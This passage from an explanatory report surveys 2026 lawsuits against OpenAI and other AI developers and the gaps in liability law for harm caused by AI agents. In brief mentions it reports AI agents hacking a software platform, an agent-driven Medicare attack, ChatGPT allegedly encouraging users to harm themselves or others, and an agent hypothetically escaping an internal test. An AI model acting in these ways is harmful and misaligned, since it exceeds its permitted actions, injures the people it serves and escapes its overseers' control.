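In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could order better monitoring of agents and that pretrial exchange of evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could keep much of that evidence private. No court has yet ruled on either legal claim. Even a complete victory for California would do more to regulate OpenAI than to compensate anyone, because the penalties would go to public authorities.

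#### The other suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Its case mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that Florida asked the judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that he had not decided by mid-November. Eight other states sued in October over users whom ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged to hurt themselves or others. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued the company over a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

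On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want an immediate ban on developing models more capable than each company's current best. A court is unlikely to halt an industry under an unfair competition law, and judges would probably consider that a decision for legislators. The suits still show that when legislators do little, people ask judges to do a regulator's work.

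The nonprofits rely on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). A developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it.

#### What the law still misses

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) reports that gaps in liability for AI agents remain, "especially for AI model developers". Criminal law is a poor fit because many offences require intent or knowledge. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that an agent can have neither (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had the required intent or knowledge, which is very difficult when the agent does something nobody directed or foresaw.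 Australia's proposed failure-to-prevent offence is meant to avoid this problem.

Europe's new rules on defective products, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness. They cover only products that a company has put on the market, so they probably would not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test. They also exclude free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a hospital could not use the rules to recover its own losses.

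American negligence law has a different gap, for people who lose money but suffer no injury or property damage. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of residents from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued over the customers they had lost. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019, partly because it saw no obvious place to draw the line on who should be compensated. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, thousands of shops could lose revenue and have no negligence claim against its developer.
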